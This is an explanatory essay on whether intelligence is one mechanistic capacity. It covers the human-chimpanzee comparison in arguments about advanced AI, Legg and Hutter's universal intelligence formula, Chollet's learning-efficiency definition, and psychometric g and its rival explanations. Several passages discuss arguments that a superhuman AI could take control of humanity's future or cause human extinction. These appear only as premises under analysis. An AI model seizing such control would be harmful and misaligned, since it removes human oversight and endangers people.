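# Is intelligence a single mechanistic capacity? The human-chimpanzee comparison in arguments about advanced AI

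## What does it mean to call intelligence a single mechanistic capacity, and why do chimpanzees come into it?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor an engineer prepared the agent for. A domain is a class of related problems, such as navigation, chess or social reasoning. Humans have more of this ability than any other known animal, and much of the writing on advanced AI treats it as the product of a physical mechanism, so that engineers could reproduce and increase it. The biological evidence for this view comes mostly from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share most of their DNA, and their brains follow the same plan, with the human one roughly three times larger, yet only humans build cities. The argument is that if such a small biological difference had such a large result, a modest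 change in a mind can have vast effects, and AI could be the next such change.

Many readers will meet the argument through Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superhuman AI would end in human extinction. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they point out that chimpanzees write no science papers at all, not even mediocre ones that fail to replicate. They infer that human ancestors crossed a threshold some time after the two lineages split, and say that to the naked eye it looks as if "some kind of dam broke". They use "human-level intelligence" to mean whatever quality lets humans build and maintain a technological civilisation.

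That definition describes something humans achieve as a species. No one smelts the iron, grows the food and works out the orbit alone, so the definition leaves open how much of this intelligence is in an individual brain and how much depends on exchange between people.

In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that generality has no mature formal theory and comes in degrees, and that human intelligence is not universal, since unaided people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs. They compare a general learner to a newcomer who studies a map of the town, while her neighbour memorises the route to each shop. The neighbour may be quicker on her own routes, but the map reader can drive anywhere and could even help to lay out the streets of another town.

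### Three claims that travel together

Calling intelligence "a single mechanistic capacity" makes two claims, and a third usually accompanies them. The mechanistic claim is that physical processes produce intelligence, and that people could in principle understand and build such processes. The unity claim is that one capacity, rather than many separate ones, accounts for success across domains. The scalability claim is that more hardware, better algorithms or both can raise this capacity well above the human level.

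Of the three, the mechanistic claim is probably the easiest to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* by recalling vitalism, the once common belief that chemistry and physics could never explain life. They also mention amnesiacs who repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that the brain is running some reproducible calculation. They further argue that human intelligence must have some underlying pattern that human genes were able to exploit again and again. The brains that chipped handaxes later invented nuclear reactors without first evolving a specialised area for the task, while a bee's brain is specialised for hives and cannot also build dams.

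This last step is an argument that intelligence is a single capacity, or close to one, which does not follow from the claim that intelligence is mechanistic. Even if the brain is entirely physical, it could consist largely of specialised mechanisms, each suited to its own kind of problem, a view that psychologists call modularity. Humans might then be able to solve a wide range of problems because they have many such mechanisms and a good way of combining them, and the reactor would be evidence that the mechanisms combine well.

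Yudkowsky and Soares define an intelligence as anything that predicts the world and steers it towards some outcome, a definition that any number of different mechanisms could meet. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare this to a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles, which all turn some other kind of energy into motion but have very little in common inside. They see the same variety among the stock market, which predicts share prices, the chess program Stockfish, and the human brain.

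The claim that intelligence is a single thing therefore has a weak reading, that mental abilities are correlated enough for one word to be useful, and a strong reading, that one mechanism underlies them. The Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares the 0.72 correlation between people's verbal and mathematical scores with the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of their two hands, and concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the way that strength is. That seems fair, but strength depends on muscle, nerves, bone and practice, not on a single organ. Correlations like these support the weak reading, and the strong one needs further evidence.

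Intelligence could also be a single thing without being mechanistic. Someone who thinks that true intelligence comes from an ineffable part of the human spirit can consistently believe that it is one indivisible thing.

Whether intelligence is a single capacity is a separate question from how far it can scale. A light microscope works on one principle, and lens makers improved it for centuries until they reached a limit set by the wavelength of light. Seeing much finer detail required a different mechanism, which used electrons. A single capacity for solving problems could have a similar limit, at the human level or somewhat above it. Tasks also have limits. If Anyone Builds It explains that better predictors tend to converge on the same predictions because there is only one reality to predict. A mind that already predicts something almost perfectly therefore has little left to gain on that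 task.

Engineers could push many separate skills past the human level one at a time, as they did with chess, without any common capacity behind them. They could also do it without understanding the result. Recent progress has come from what *If Anyone Builds It* calls "growing" AI systems, and ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study. Scaling by hardware still partly relies on the mechanistic claim, because it assumes that hardware matters, but it doesn't need the part about understanding.

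Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is a single capacity. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call the two opposed starting points intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity on which all systems can in principle be compared, while pluralists think it consists of diverse, context-dependent capacities that no universal measure can capture.

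Whether one treats intelligence as a single capacity affects how one reads ordinary evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity. It concludes that an AI system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, and that one that excels at an IQ test may have little breadth beyond it.

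### Four uses of the comparison

Chimpanzees turn up in at least four different arguments about AI.

One concerns cognitive returns, the gain in problem-solving ability from an added unit of brain, computing power or design effort. If tripling brain size made the difference between termite-fishing sticks and rockets, the returns on a larger brain look very high, and the returns on more computing power may be too. Yudkowsky developed this argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He and Soares are more tentative in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, written in the summer of 2025. They say that "just a little bit more scale" might close the remaining gap between chatbots and people, as happened between chimpanzee and human brains, or that it might take one new algorithmic idea, or four, and that nobody knows which.

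The image of the breaking dam belongs to a different argument, about the timing of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. People disagree about how fast and how abrupt takeoff will be. This argument uses the human case as a precedent for a sudden jump because, on this account, evolution changed brains in small steps and then the results came all at once.

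A third argument is that superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, is possible. Chimpanzees show that a mind can be capable and still be far surpassed, and there is no obvious reason why humans should be the most capable minds possible. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, disputes the inference. He counts symbolic language and cumulative technological innovation as the main differences between the species, and describes the gap as a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", meaning an advantage gained by crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. Cumulative technological innovation is part of what anthropologists call cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what any individual could invent.

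The comparison is also used in arguments about control. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, decide the future of life on earth, including the future of chimpanzees, and a superhuman AI might come to stand in the same relation to humans. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this reasoning "pretty compelling" before questioning it, and cites a 2017 reply by Yudkowsky to the AI researcher François Chollet as an example of its use.

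An objection can defeat one of these arguments without affecting another. If most of the human advantage comes from cumulative culture, then the tripling of brain size contributed less than it seemed to, which weakens the argument about returns, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans. If the rise of humans was slow and gradual throughout, it is not a precedent for an abrupt takeoff, but this doesn't show how intelligent minds can become.

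Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly distinguish an AI's level of intelligence from its ability to take control. If Anyone Builds It calls an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though perhaps only mildly, and "superintelligent" if it is so far ahead that even groups of humans cannot compete with it in any practically important domain. They think an AI could probably cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

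### From the last common ancestor to *Homo sapiens*

All four arguments rely on the natural history of humans and chimpanzees, whose lineages both descend from an extinct ape population called their last common ancestor. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists other estimates of 5 to 7 million years, at least 7 to 8 million, and 10.6 million, the last extrapolated from mutation rates in non-human apes. Six or seven million years is a reasonable round number, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

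The fossil record of hominins, the species on the human side of the split, begins at about the same time. The earliest candidate is *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, from Chad, at around 7 million years ago. If it is a hominin, the split must be older than the genomic date just given. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the *Sahelanthropus* braincase at some 360 to 370 ml, less than the modern chimpanzee average of 405 ml. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, more than two million years later, had a braincase no larger. So the human line had brains no larger than a chimpanzee's for a long time after the split.

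Raymond Dart named the genus *Australopithecus* in 1925 from a child's skull found in a quarry at Taung, South Africa. *Dart and the Taung juvenile* (Rowan and Wood, 2024) recounts that the skull combined a small brain with relatively human-like teeth and jaws. Dart inferred from the position of the opening for the spinal cord that the child relied more on its feet to get around than living apes do. Most deposits containing the species Dart described date from 3 to 2 million years ago.

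Hominins were already making stone tools by then. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the oldest known ones, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago. Their most likely makers were *Kenyanthropus* or a late *Australopithecus*. The simple struck flakes of the Oldowan industry appear from about 2.9 million years ago. Handaxes follow at about 1.75 million, and archaeologists almost universally credit the early ones to *Homo erectus*. Fire use is certain by 780,000 years ago, and spears and wooden structures by 400,000. The earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, although *From fossils to mind* notes that only skulls younger than 35,000 years fall within the range of brain shapes seen today. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* dates the start of plant and animal domestication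 to 12,000 to 10,000 years ago.

This order of events complicates the remark about science papers. *Homo sapiens* lived for something like 290,000 years without farms, and even longer without writing. Those people produced no science papers either, not even bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably answer that the capacity was in place and its products took time, and they make much the same point with handaxe brains and reactors. But then the date of the first cities doesn't show when the threshold was crossed or how sharp it was.

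### Cousins, not ancestors

Chimpanzees and bonobos are "our cousins, not our ancestors", writes Wilson (2021) in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, and their lineage has been evolving for as long as the human one since the two split. Researchers use living apes as stand-ins for the common ancestor because fossils of African apes from around the time of the split are so scarce. Wilson thinks the substitution is fair in many respects, because the ancestor was probably more like a chimpanzee than like a human, and surely had no language or cooking.

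Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, having separated from the chimpanzee line about 2 million years ago. But wild bonobos rarely use tools and seldom hunt, and the females dominate the males, so a reconstruction of the common ancestor that starts from bonobos looks rather different from one that starts from chimpanzees. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, argue for starting from bonobos. Among more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimbs, they found only four minor changes on the chimpanzee side since the split from humans, and none in bonobos since they and chimpanzees separated. These muscles have changed remarkably little, but that does not show how the ancestor thought.

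Hands may have changed more. A long thumb relative to the fingers allows a firm precision grip, and Key considers it likely that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had one. Living chimpanzees do not, which helps explain their inefficient grip and may help explain why they never took up flaked stone tools. If so, part of the difference in technology comes from changes in the chimpanzee hand rather than from an improvement in human minds. The gap between the two living species is the sum of the changes on both branches, so it is a mistake to attribute all of it to a bigger human brain.

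## How is general intelligence defined as success across many environments?

The claims that humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, and that an AI could be far more intelligent than humans, require a scale that covers all three. IQ doesn't work because an IQ score only compares a person with other people. The best-known proposal for a wider scale is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning agents.

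Legg and Hutter looked for common features in psychologists' definitions of intelligence. On their reading, most of these definitions describe an individual who tries to succeed at something in an environment and has to cope with situations that nobody could fully foresee. From this they drew an informal definition, by which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. The definition names no faculties such as memory or reasoning, so it can apply to a fly or a chess program as well as to a person.

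### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines, but rewards can convey it, as treats do when training a dog. In one example, a player guesses each round how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a good learner who kept seeing two heads would suspect that the coins were biased and change the guess.

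An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where that total can never exceed 1. Without this cap, they would have to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. For example, an agent that gets 0.9 per round from the start has 90 after a hundred rounds. An agent that explores for eighty rounds at 0.2 per round and then gets 1.0 per round has only 36 by then, but eventually overtakes the first. With the cap, how much speed matters depends on how each environment distributes its rewards over time.

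Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so no average can count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58.

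To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no short program at all. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

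Here π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. Σ adds up the results over every environment that has a computable description and stays within the cap. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this scale. It gets a lot of reward in one environment, which has little weight because it is fairly complex, and almost none in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and mostly repeats the actions that brought the most reward. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, scores highest, though no real computer could run it. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs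 each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter don't know how high humans would score on their measure. Much of the human brain handles information from human sense organs, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. So in principle the formula puts humans and chimpanzees on one scale, but it gives no estimate of the distance between them.

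### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Specialist A is perfect in one environment and poor in the rest, while generalist B is fairly good in all three. An agent's score is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its environment.

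| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of specialist A | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Reward of generalist B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Original weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | A 0.55, B 0.525 |
| Reversed weights | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | A 0.175, B 0.525 |

With the original weights, the specialist, A, scores higher because the one environment it does well in is the simplest. If the order of complexity is reversed, A's score drops to 0.175 and B's stays the same, even though neither agent behaves differently.

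Complexities can change like this because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes a long program in most languages, but would take a very short one in a language with a built-in command for chess. The formula therefore needs a fixed reference machine, an idealised computer for measuring all the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines never changes a complexity by more than the length of that program. But a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the invented case two bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

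In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. (They scale the rewards so that the total cannot exceed 1.) The weights can be chosen so that this environment carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Any agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of how well either performs in other environments.

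Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but permanently stops all reward the first time the agent departs from it. If the measure gives this environment enough weight, the chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This works for any computable policy, including doing nothing. An AIXI agent designed for one reference machine can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is scored on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

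Such a perverse machine may seem an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. Requiring that the machine need only a short program to imitate a standard one doesn't help much, because somebody still has to choose the standard. A perverse machine could also meet that requirement, since its program needs only about ten extra bits if the ordinary environments keep a thousandth of the weight.

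These results prove that mathematics alone doesn't settle who is more intelligent than whom. They don't prove that measures based on simple, ordinary machines would differ on whether humans outrank chimpanzees, and it would be surprising if many did. But measures that rank humans and chimpanzees in the same order could still differ on the size of the gap, which arguments about cognitive returns depend on.

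Even with a sensible reference machine, most of the weight falls on very simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100 bits. A single environment of 100 bits has a weight of less than one part in 10^30. An environment such as a forest or a conversation presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so most of what people do better than chimpanzees would hardly affect the score.

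### No test and no free lunch

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every possible input. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer their measure as a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. Statisticians can check a sequence only for the regularities they think of, but they don't redefine randomness to match their checks. A practical test could run an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments and use a computable stand-in for complexity. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does something similar with letter series such as "a, d, g, j", and people who took it got plausible results. However, people taking the C-Test only have to predict, not act.

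Another objection starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. For example, suppose an agent sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and guesses the last. The sixteen possible sequences form eight pairs that share their first three digits and differ in the last. Any guess is right for one sequence in a pair and wrong for the other, so every rule for guessing gets eight out of sixteen.

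If that were the right way to count, no agent could be more generally intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't count every environment equally. Once 0000 weighs more than 0001, an agent that expects patterns to continue does better than one that doesn't. The reply is correct, but it means an agent can only be generally intelligent relative to some assumption about which problems matter. In their measure, that assumption comes from the preference for simplicity and the choice of reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

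Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object on more basic grounds that the definition takes the agent, the environment and the goal as given. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problems it will solve. They add that the definition fits poorly where several agents develop their goals by interacting with each other. Much of human life is like this, and humans set themselves the goal of going to the moon. Legg and Hutter would say that intelligence without a goal is unobservable and has no practical consequences. That is a fair defence of using goals to measure intelligence, but it doesn't explain where the goals come from.

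### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that measuring success is itself a mistake. Success at a task shows skill, and developers can give a machine skill without making it intelligent, either by building in the relevant knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. After OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below championship level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

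When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, because no one is born knowing chess and the player must have learnt it using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. The inference fails for a machine that became good at chess by another route. Chollet argues that the machine's skill then reflects the intelligence of its engineers.

His formal set-up therefore separates the learner from what it learns. During training, an "intelligent system" meets situations from a task, receives feedback and produces a "skill program". That program must then handle new situations from the task without further help from the system. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond what that knowledge and experience prepared it for. If two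 systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter disagree that intelligence is relative to resources. In their view, a rat with human abilities would be no more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain. Their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from data, so they are not far from Chollet on the value of experience. They differ from him most over the knowledge an agent starts with. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could get close to the highest score by memorising what AIXI would do in the opening rounds. By Chollet's standard, such an agent has shown no intelligence because it has learnt nothing.

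Chollet's definition changes how one should compare humans with chimpanzees. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists four kinds of innate human knowledge: about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space. He describes this knowledge as evolutionarily ancient and largely shared with other primates. If so, the difference in what the two species achieve must come mainly from how efficiently they learn or from what they experience. A human child has years of conversation and teaching, so comparing an educated adult with a wild chimpanzee mixes the two causes and, by Chollet's standard, does not measure intelligence.

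### Is human intelligence general?

Chollet insists on a stated scope because he thinks no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is a useful general notion. Human bodies can do many things that evolution never selected for, such as playing basketball, but they cannot survive on Venus or in most other parts of the universe.

Chollet believes that the mind is limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, a task that resembles ordinary navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and are practically helpless in four. Combining many people's efforts or using external tools extends this range, but he thinks only incrementally.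 These limits apply to what people do well, and someone with unlimited time and paper might exceed them.

Since every mind has such a profile, Chollet considers universal intelligence the wrong goal and rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He would measure AI against the range of tasks that matter to humans, because that is the only range we can currently assess. But he sees no reason to think that humans learn as efficiently as possible, and he allows that a machine might also have a wider scope than ours.

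In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) reports broad agreement on this point among AI researchers. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", writes that no real system, human or machine, can have unlimited generality, because time and memory are limited. He thinks humans are quite unlikely to have reached the maximum, even for the environment in which they evolved. He also notes that animal psychology has no clear way to rank general intelligence across species, or even to settle whether cats or dogs are smarter.

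### Defining generality by the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky defines general intelligence by comparison with chimpanzees, so he does not need an absolute scale. He means a cognitive ability that is "significantly more generally applicable" than theirs. He attributes the difference to some set of factors present in human brains and missing from chimpanzee brains. He does not specify the factors, because a definition that described the mechanism would assume a theory that nobody has yet established. The definition also does not require humans to be perfectly general. They learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is by objective standards the simpler problem.

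The definition also separates generality from human-level performance. The two are easy to confuse because humans are the only known example of a mind so much more general than a chimpanzee's. Natural selection also equipped people for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, and a general learner might lack some of those abilities. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an AI could be highly general and still weaker than a human overall. Its strengths and weaknesses would follow a different pattern from those of a child or an impaired adult. Goertzel similarly expects that by the time a machine matches people in every respect, it will be far ahead of them in many, so "human-level" would be an odd name for it.

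If general intelligence is defined as the kind of ability that goes well beyond the chimpanzee's, then by definition humans have it and chimpanzees don't, and the gap between the species cannot also count as evidence for that. The definition refers only to a set of factors, which could include language or a long childhood. It still has to be shown that these factors add up to one central capability, as Yudkowsky thinks they do.

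### One word, perhaps several concepts

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including IQ, reward maximisation and learning efficiency. He judges them by criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for replacing vague everyday concepts with scientific ones. The new concept should be exact, simple, fruitful for further science, and close enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. Zoologists made such a replacement when they stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap thought a replacement could be more or less satisfactory than its rivals, but that it made little sense to ask whether it was true.

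Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six, but thinks it leaves out how an agent benefits from its predictions. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's pairing of prediction and steering.

He also warns that "intelligent" should mean the same thing when we compare two machines as when we compare two people. Otherwise we are using one word for two concepts. Carnap decided that this had happened with "probability", which sometimes meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim and sometimes how often something occurs in the long run. The warning applies to every argument from chimpanzees to AI. If humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in the range of things they can learn, and a new AI model differs from an old one mostly in skill at tasks its developers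 trained it for, then the two differences are not on the same scale.

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's, like the one based on prediction and steering, leave open whether intelligence is a single capacity. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities such as planning and reasoning, and say that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. They would call an impossibly large table of ready-made answers intelligent if it performed well enough. In the invented case with three environments, an agent could consist of three unrelated specialists and a switch that recognises which environment it is in. It would score up to 0.875 and easily beat the generalist, but its score would not reveal that it contained three mechanisms.

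Chollet's definition excludes the table of answers but allows a learner made of many parts. He counts the brain's built-in strategies for learning, such as its assumptions about cause and effect, as intelligence itself, and he treats them as something research has yet to explain. A system could learn efficiently because it has one excellent method or several dozen.

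## Do mental tests of people and animals point to one capacity?

Psychologists have used test scores to investigate whether the mind has one excellent method or several dozen. In 1904 Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, reported that people who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Skill in languages could instead have been unrelated to skill in mathematics, or have come at its expense. Researchers have since found positive correlations among nearly all the mental tests they have given to people. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on a general intelligence, which he called *g*, and on a specific ability, *s*.

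### How researchers extract a g factor

According to *g versus c*, Spearman extracted g with one of the earliest forms of factor analysis. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden variables that would account for a table of correlations. Many researchers use a close relative, principal component analysis. They put all the tests on the same scale and find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people.

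*Factors affecting pitch discrimination performance*, a study of hearing, gave healthy volunteers eleven standard tests of memory, attention, speed and verbal fluency. The best single weighted sum of their scores accounted for 41.5 per cent of the variation. All eleven tests contributed, with weights from 0.19 for repeating a string of digits to 0.36 for a timed test in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order. The researchers used the sum as a stand-in for general intelligence, and others now do the same calculation with AI models' benchmark scores.

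The best sum would account for one eleventh of the variation (9 per cent) if the eleven tests had nothing in common, and all of it if they measured exactly the same thing. For n tests that all correlate equally at r, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so 41.5 per cent corresponds to correlations of about 0.36.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence* that g typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores on human test batteries. Narrower abilities and individual tests account for the rest. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven such abilities, including verbal fluency and spatial visualisation, as a rival to Spearman's theory. Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that the two views are compatible if the narrower abilities sit below a general one in a hierarchy. Most psychologists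 now accept some such hierarchy, largely because John Carroll found g throughout more than 460 sets of test data he analysed in 1993.

The g factor also predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than narrower abilities do, and it correlates with brain size. However, Burkart and colleagues describe it as a property of the whole brain rather than of any one part, and a number that summarises test scores and predicts outcomes well could still have many causes.

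### Correlations without a general capacity

About ten years after Spearman's first paper, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such correlations can arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 separate processes, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test uses 400 of these processes, chosen at random, and the score is the sum of the person's strengths in them. On average, two tests will share 160 of their 400 processes, so the expected correlation between their scores is 160/400, or 0.4.

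In general, if two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the processes, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). When both shares are 0.4, this is again 0.4. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a general factor that accounts for 40 per cent of the variation. Psychologists typically find the same share in people, yet the imagined mind has no general capacity.

Spearman also argued that if one factor causes all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. Real tables of correlations fit this pattern fairly well. But Thomson's model produces the same pattern, because the expected correlation, √(p₁ × p₂), is the product of √p₁ and √p₂. The table gives the expected correlations between four invented tests and the share of the processes that each test draws on.

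| | Arithmetic (64%) | Mazes (36%) | Reaction time (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies (81%) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic (64%) | | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mazes (36%) | | | 0.30 |

A single general factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would give exactly the same correlations, so nobody could tell from them which mechanism was at work. Real tests surely don't draw on the brain at random, and two verbal tests presumably have more in common than a verbal and a spatial one. Thomson's model can allow for this, and it then also yields narrower groups of abilities.

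Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. In their model, the processes start out independent, and then growth in one promotes growth in the others. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes a story easier to remember. In a simplified version with two abilities, each settles at its own natural limit plus a fifth of the other's level. Someone whose limits are both 100 reaches 125 in each. If the first limit is 120 instead, the person reaches about 146 in the first ability and 129 in the second, although the second limit hasn't changed. If the two limits vary independently and equally across people, the final abilities correlate at 0.38.

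Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes but drops the random draws. Some processes serve only verbal tasks or only spatial ones. Others, such as those behind attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), are needed for most tests and act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of a puzzle's rules half the time will fail about half the puzzles, however good they are at picturing shapes. In this theory, g is a summary of the scores and causes nothing. The theory fits the strong correlation between g and working memory, which Burkart and colleagues put at 0.72 on average.

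These explanations have different consequences for the unity claim. In Thomson's model, improving one process out of a thousand has almost no effect. Under mutualism, improving one ability gradually improves others, and widening a bottleneck would raise scores on many tests at once. So a local improvement might raise many abilities even in a mind with no general capacity.

Training experiments could help decide between them, but the results are disputed. Burkart and colleagues report that working-memory training can raise general intelligence, though not every procedure succeeds. *Negative results are needed to show the specific value of a cultural explanation for g* (Arslan, von Borell and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found the evidence too weak to establish that such training raises general intelligence.

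### General intelligence in mice and monkeys

Burkart and colleagues argue that other animals have general intelligence. Their best evidence comes from mice. Researchers test each mouse on several kinds of learning, typically finding its way in a water maze, telling odours apart, and learning to fear a signal. A general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation, and it correlates with attention and working memory, as human g does. Mice with high scores were also better at inferring what an unfamiliar item meant by eliminating the familiar ones. One team compared the factor in 43 mice with 21 other measures and found that neither fear nor general activity explained it. Another team tested 60 mice and found no general factor.

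Fewer studies have tested primates. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave eleven tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. They found a general factor and no narrower ones.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Burkart and colleagues with 28 commentaries. In one of them, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) accept that animals have a g factor but deny that it is evidence of general intelligence. Random changes to a complex system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to make all of them worse. Some animals carry more harmful mutations than others, so their abilities will correlate even if each ability has its own mechanism. Similarly, cars with weak brakes probably tend to have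 dim headlights, because some cars are older than others, even though brakes and headlights are separate devices.

Arden and Zietsch predict that researchers will find a g factor in most species, including those without general intelligence. They cite evidence that people with lower test scores tend to have more stretches of DNA where the copies inherited from each parent are identical, which lets harmful recessive variants take effect. Arslan and colleagues note that test scores also correlate with health and height, which are not mental abilities. They conclude that we should expect some correlation between abilities even if the mind consists entirely of specialised modules.

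I think this objection largely succeeds against treating g as evidence for a single mechanism, because it explains the correlations without requiring any of them to be wrong.

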